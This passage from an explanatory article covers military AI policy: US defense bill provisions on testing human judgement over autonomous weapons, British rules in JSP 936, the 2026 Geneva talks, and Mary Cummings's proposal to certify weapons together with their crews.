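The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, and trials with dozens of crews are expensive. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill also doesn't explain what appropriate human judgement would look like. Adding an abort button would easily meet a requirement for a way to intervene, but it is much harder to show that crews use the button correctly.

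The House passed its own version in July. It would set up a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The full Senate had not taken up its committee's bill by mid-November. The law firm briefing *Defense Readout* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) reports that staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't pass a final bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both versions lapse and work starts again under Democratic leadership.

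### Rules outside the United States

Britain's main rulebook is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers military AI from design to withdrawal from service and makes senior officers responsible for its use in their part of the armed forces. The American directive applies only to weapons, but the British rules apply to AI in general, so they can cover software that only recommends targets. This matters because people may approve the software's mistakes. It is less clear how far rules written for AI apply to an older battery that follows fixed programmed rules, such as the Patriot of 1991.

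British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The phrase, like the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not specify what a crew must be able to do. Neither country appears to publish a maximum rate at which crews may miss faults.

An international standard is at least two years away. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva on 21 November 2026 agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has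 also resisted binding rules.

If an international agreement requires human control but not testing, a government could comply by putting an untrained person at a console. A testing requirement would be more meaningful but harder to enforce, because enemies could learn from detailed results which faults crews fail to catch. Governments might agree to disclose their methods, such as how many crews they tested and how long the watches lasted, while keeping the results secret.

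### Certifying the weapon instead

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019) that the debate focuses too much on control in the moment. People make serious targeting mistakes too, especially under stress and time pressure. She would instead require rigorous tests showing that an autonomous weapon performs better than people in similar circumstances.

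Her proposal fits weapons that nobody can reach after launch, because all checking has to happen beforehand anyway. It also fits engagements too fast for a person to judge. If a trial shows that crews with a 15-second veto stop as many valid engagements as wrong ones, their presence may do more harm than good. Officials can also take their time examining test results, which nobody can do with an operator's decision under fire.

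But certification depends on the same statistics as the backstop. Suppose trained people wrongly fire at 1 friendly aircraft in 10,000. To show that a weapon does better, testers would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a mistake, and nearly all of these would have to be simulated. Testers must also compare the weapon and the people under the same conditions. A machine that beats tired operators on clear recorded images may do worse than they would in fog or against a decoy.

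A certificate also covers only the conditions that testers tried. Patriot might have passed a trial against a heavy missile attack and then been sent to the 2003 war, where nearly all the air traffic was friendly. Cummings's test would prevent this only if officials restricted the certificate to the tested conditions, somebody noticed when those conditions changed, and commanders then respected the restriction.

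Certification and human control are therefore easier to combine than her title implies. Officials could certify the weapon and its crew together, using trials with and without people at the controls. The certificate might allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles, where crews had not improved the results, and require a person's approval to fire at aircraft, where crews had prevented most of the mistakes. It would specify the software version and the crew's size, training and maximum watch length, and it would lapse if any of these changed.
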